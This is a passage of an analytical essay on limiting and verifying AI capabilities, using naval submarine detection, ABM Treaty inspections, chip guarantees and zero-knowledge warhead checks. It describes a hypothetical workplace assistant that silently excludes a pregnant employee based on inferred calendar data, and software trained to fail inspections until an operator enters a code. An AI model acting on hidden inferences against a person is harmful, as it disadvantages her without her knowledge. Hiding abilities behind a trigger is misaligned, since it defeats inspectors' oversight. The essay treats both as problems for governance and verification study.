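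Lawmakers had an understandable reason to write the bans this way, because software meant to infer character or feelings from a face is often unreliable and people cannot easily hide their faces. But the bans do not cover written evidence, from which language models can infer a great deal.

The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not stop a navy from training software to find submarines.

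European rules are difficult to enforce against companies based elsewhere. Clearview AI, an American company, had collected more than 30 billion photos from the internet for facial recognition. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million under the EU's older privacy law. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that the law did not apply to it.

### Inference and determined users

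Suppose a woman has not told her employer that she is pregnant, and the company's AI assistant can read her calendar, which lists several hospital appointments. If her manager asks whether she is pregnant, the assistant may refuse to answer. But if he asks which of his staff are likely to be available next spring, it may leave her off the list without saying why. A refusal keeps the fact out of answers the developer thought to block, but what the assistant has inferred can still affect its other answers.

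Keeping her calendar from the assistant works better, provided that nothing else it can read implies the same thing. That is hard to guarantee if it also has her emails and requests for time off. A law against treating pregnant workers worse still applies however the manager found out. But to use it, she would have to discover why she was left off the list, which even the manager may not know.

Suppose the manager is determined to find out. He can reword the question or take her calendar to a system that does not refuse. If the company has locked the calendar away, he first has to get hold of it or find other evidence. The law cannot stop him from trying, but the threat of penalties may deter him and the company, at least if a court can reach both. A refusal is therefore most useful for preventing accidental or casual disclosure. Whether he can get the evidence elsewhere and whether anyone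 can punish him for using it matter more when someone is determined to learn the fact.

### Keeping quiet and keeping hidden

When a secret is open, the user often supports the restriction. In the family with the unfair will, everyone already knows the secret, so Amelia's assistant only has to avoid announcing it. A developer can have the system avoid the subject or ask her before it sends anything to a group. Amelia would not want to get around such a rule, because an announcement would embarrass her as much as anyone. Restricting what the system says can therefore be enough, even though it knows the secret. This would not stop a relative who wanted to force a confrontation, but that relative could write the message without an AI system.

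A submarine's position is different because a rival navy does not know it, wants it badly and needs to learn it only once, in private. The navy is unlikely to ask a commercial assistant that might refuse. It can run its own software on its own sonar recordings, with no outside developer to add a filter and no foreign court to fine it. Refusals in public systems would not prevent this, but they can still keep a hobbyist from working out a sailing date and posting it online.

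## Whether rivals could agree on such limits and check them

All of these methods depend on the developer being willing to accept limits. A navy that trains its own software to find a rival's submarines answers only to its government, which would probably restrain it only if the rival's government also restrained its own navy.

### When restraint pays

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to build AI systems that search for the other's missile submarines. The table shows one state's payoffs, in invented units, under three assumptions about the search's other uses.

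| Own choice, rival's choice | Search only threatens the rival | Search also protects one's own submarines a little | Search protects them a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain, restrain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Restrain, search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, restrain | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Search, search | 4 | 7 | 9 |

In the first column, even a state that searches alone does worse than under mutual restraint, because a frightened rival is dangerous. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, write that such a rival might build more silos and mobile missiles, or plan to launch its weapons on warning, before an attack lands. They cite a 2024 report in which an American weapons laboratory favored mobile land-based missiles, partly because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines.

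Under that assumption, each state does best to copy the other. It will restrain itself only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that its rival is doing the same. If it puts that chance at 60%, restraint is worth 4.8 on average and search 5.2, so two states that would both prefer restraint may both search out of fear. Inspections could solve this fairly easily, because neither state wants to cheat and each gains by proving that it hasn't.

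Search can also protect a state's own missile submarines, since software that can find a rival's missile submarine can also find an attack submarine trailing one of the state's own. The second column adds 3 points for this. Each state now does better by searching whatever its rival does, so both search and get 7 instead of the 8 they would get if neither did. Inspections would now have to deter cheating. If the only penalty for getting caught is that the rival starts searching too, a state gains by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is at least one half.

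The third column adds 5 points. Both states then do better if both search than if both refrain, so neither wants an agreement. If Stefanick is right that sensors in home waters help the hider most, the protective value is considerable, and a ban on all submarine-hunting software would be a bad agreement. A ban on hunting only in the rival's patrol areas might still be a good one.

### The treaty that limited missile defense

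The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. These systems can support a first strike as well as defend against one, because they can intercept surviving missiles that the other side launches in retaliation. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that even a well-executed attack would probably miss some submarines or mobile launchers, so only missile defense could make it viable.

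According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Suppose one surviving submarine fires 20 warheads and the defender aims two interceptors at each. If each interceptor hits or misses independently, the chance of stopping all 20 warheads is about 1%. With eight interceptors per warhead, or 160 in all, it is about 97%. A rival that saw such a defense being built would have reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it, which is how the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains the danger of an arms race.

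The ABM Treaty, signed in May 1972, prohibited missile defenses covering a whole country. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a later protocol reduced the areas each side could defend from two to one, where it could keep 100 launchers and missiles. Neither side could develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Both also promised not to transfer ABM systems to other states.

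Each side checked the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Under Article XII, as NTI summarizes it, neither side could interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A joint commission handled questions about compliance. The monitoring worked because a missile defense needs launchers and large radars, which take years to build and are visible from above.

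Even so, the parties had trouble separating ABM systems from other defenses and spent many sessions on the problem after a 1993 review, according to Fredsakademiet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Sonar raises the same difficulty, since navies also use it to protect convoys and harbors.

On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the treaty. Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* reports that supporters argued the country had to leave to test and build a limited national missile defense. A limited defense could not have stopped a full Russian attack, so its supporters must have valued it for other reasons. In the terms of the game, the United States had moved from the first column toward the third. The treaty ended after nearly 30 years because one side came to want something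 different, which better inspections could not have prevented.

### Why an AI limit is harder to check

Suppose inspectors play 300 submarine recordings to a rival's software, and it misses every submarine. If it could detect 1% of them, it would miss all 300 only about 5% of the time. The inspectors can therefore be fairly sure that it detects fewer than 1% of submarines in recordings like theirs, provided that it was performing at its full ability. One detection would have proved that the software has the ability, but the rival could have trained it to fail until an operator enters a code. Even if the ability had been removed, the rival could restore it with a little more training after the inspection, as the experiments on relearning suggest.

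The inspectors also have to know that they are testing the right software. The rival can show them one version and keep another on a drive in a safe, and satellites can't detect a copied file.

Chips are easier to count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips, which could report what each chip has been doing or block forbidden work. An international body would oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and inspect a random sample. If it closely examined one in every 1,000 finished devices, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a lone compromised device. Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to get a powerful model out of the monitored system.

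Their scheme is therefore better suited to preventing a huge secret training run than to controlling a finished program. They concede that it would be hard to prove that a government has no secret data center, and they would rely partly on spies to look for unexplained buildings or AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. A program that sorts sonar signals probably needs far less computing power than the models they have in mind, and they would exempt consumer chips, which can run and fine-tune smaller models.

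Governments may not notice when a rival makes a breakthrough. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the defense analyst Iskander Rehman recalls that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe it. Rehman doubts that anything similar will reveal an advance in AI. Private companies make this worse because they may develop military technology without their own government knowing, which would leave the government unable to declare it.

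### How long a company's restriction lasts

Without an agreement between states, companies can still restrict their own models, but that keeps an ability from other people only until someone releases the weights of an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay on a general index of AI performance. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

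The delay is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for two slightly earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Anthropic at first gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that an open-weight Chinese model was also strong at this.

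Raschka dates each score from the first publicly available closed model to reach it, but notes that companies may have reached it earlier in private. A restriction that begins when a model is finished could therefore last somewhat longer.

A few months may help against someone trying to work out a submarine's sailing date from posts and purchase orders, a task that depends on general reasoning. In that time a navy could change how it orders supplies and schedules leave. But the figures are a poor guide to sonar, because general benchmarks do not test whether a model can find a submarine in a noisy recording. A navy is also more likely to lack good recordings of its rival's submarines than a good model, and releasing model weights would not supply those recordings.

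### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear inspectors face a problem similar to the one with AI. Past agreements between the United States and Russia counted deployed weapons by the missiles, submarines and bombers that carried them. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a real warhead, but its owner would insist that they learn nothing about its design.

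The usual answer is an information barrier, in which a machine measures the warhead, keeps the readings inside and shows only a green or a red light. The warhead's owner needs to be sure that the machine does not leak the readings, and the inspector that a green light is accurate. The machine would probably stay with the owner between visits, so the inspector has good reason to worry about tampering.

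Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, suggest never recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts those too. If both buckets hold 1,046 marbles, the bags match, but Bob cannot tell whether each bag held 46 or 60. Alice could cheat by making one pair uneven, but she would succeed only if Bob left that pair until last, a chance of one in ten.

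In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) developed this into a method for verifying warheads. Glaser (2015) describes a version that uses detectors in which neutrons leave bubbles that can be counted.

1. The inspectors start with a reference warhead that they already accept as genuine.
2. The owner secretly preloads two detector arrays with the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. If 3,200 neutrons would register at one spot, the owner preloads 1,800, so that the total will be 5,000.
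3. The inspector decides at random which array goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test.
4. The owner sends neutrons through both. If the two objects match, every spot on both arrays reads about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank picture. If someone has removed plutonium from the tested object and 3,700 neutrons get through, that spot reads 5,500.

The owner might try to cheat by preparing one array to suit a fake. That works only if the inspector puts this array behind the fake, which has a probability of 1/2. After five rounds, the chance of catching the owner is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

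In simulations published in 2014 using a simplified model of a warhead's core, Glaser and colleagues could tell when 800 grams of plutonium were missing and when lead had replaced the plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the technique on real objects, confirming that two of them were identical without revealing their shape or composition. A failed test does reveal something about how the objects differ, which gives an honest owner another reason to present only genuine ones.

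### What would carry over to AI

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* suggests that the idea could be used to compare confidential data. Software is easier to compare than warheads. A standard calculation turns any file into a short number, or fingerprint, which changes if one character of the file changes. Two states could approve a program for guarding harbors, record its fingerprint and later check that a patrol ship was running the same program, without the inspectors reading its code.

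Rivals would still have to trust the computer that calculated the fingerprint. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs build its own security processor. Every output would have to pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's hardware, though both would need to trust the device's case.

An information barrier could also help with testing. A state cannot openly give its rival recordings of its own submarines, because the rival could use them to train its software. But a sealed machine could play the recordings to the rival's software and report only whether the software detected more than an agreed share. This would protect both sides' secrets, but it would not catch software that fails on purpose.

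Finding a reference object is a greater difficulty. In the warhead protocol, inspectors confirm that an object matches one they already trust. For AI, they would need a reference system known to be unable to find submarines, and no set of tests can establish that. The best candidate would be a model trained from scratch on monitored chips, using data that both states had approved. Inspectors would then rely on evidence of how the model was trained instead of on its answers. Even so, a model trained to pick out whales and fishing boats might also be good at picking out submarines.

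The protocol also does not rule out other warheads. It is still useful for disarmament, because dismantling a genuine warhead leaves its owner with one fewer, and building a replacement takes scarce material and a factory. But deleting a genuine copy of a program accomplishes nothing if the owner has kept another.

### Proposals for AI and submarine hunting

Most diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons concerns who decides to launch the weapons. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both stressed human control over that decision. A summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026 produced a non-binding commitment affirming human oversight, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. In the United States, a Senate committee has approved a ban on using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear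 targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Even that ban would presumably have let the Navy use AI to find submarines and sink them with conventional torpedoes.

People who favor limits on the search itself start from the danger to second-strike forces. The retired American general John Shanahan warns that an AI-enhanced system that could reliably locate missile submarines might erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate (Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives this as one reason states should not race to build more general AI systems.

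Su and colleagues come closest to a workable proposal. They assume that states will not accept a blanket ban on a capability that might give them an advantage, so they recommend limits on behavior, modeled on the US-Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. States could agree on safe conduct for underwater drones and other AI-enabled systems to reduce encounters with missile submarines. One potentially destabilizing activity they cite is a plan by Australia, Britain and the United States to test AI on sonar data for tracking Chinese submarines.

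Rehman gives a reason to doubt that restricting the technology would help. Underwater drones could mislead hunters by imitating the signature of a missile submarine, so a limit on military AI might take away a tool that the hiding side needs. He expects the advantage to shift between hiders and hunters, with neither keeping it for long. He says the resulting uncertainty could drive an arms race but could also discourage a first strike, because an attacker could not trust its information about where the submarines were.

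The political prospects for agreement are also poor. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States and China are abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Washington has publicly committed to winning what it regards as an economic and technological race.

Rules about conduct have a better chance because they don't restrict software, and inspectors or the other navy can sometimes catch violations. A drone found in a forbidden patrol area is physical evidence, whatever program it was running, and a state could still use the same program to guard its own coast. Such a rule would resemble the ocean sanctuaries of the 1970s and 1980s and would face the same obstacle, that one side needs it more than the other. American missile submarines in the open Pacific are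 still very hard to find, so the United States has little reason to stop hunting China's in return for a Chinese promise not to hunt American ones.
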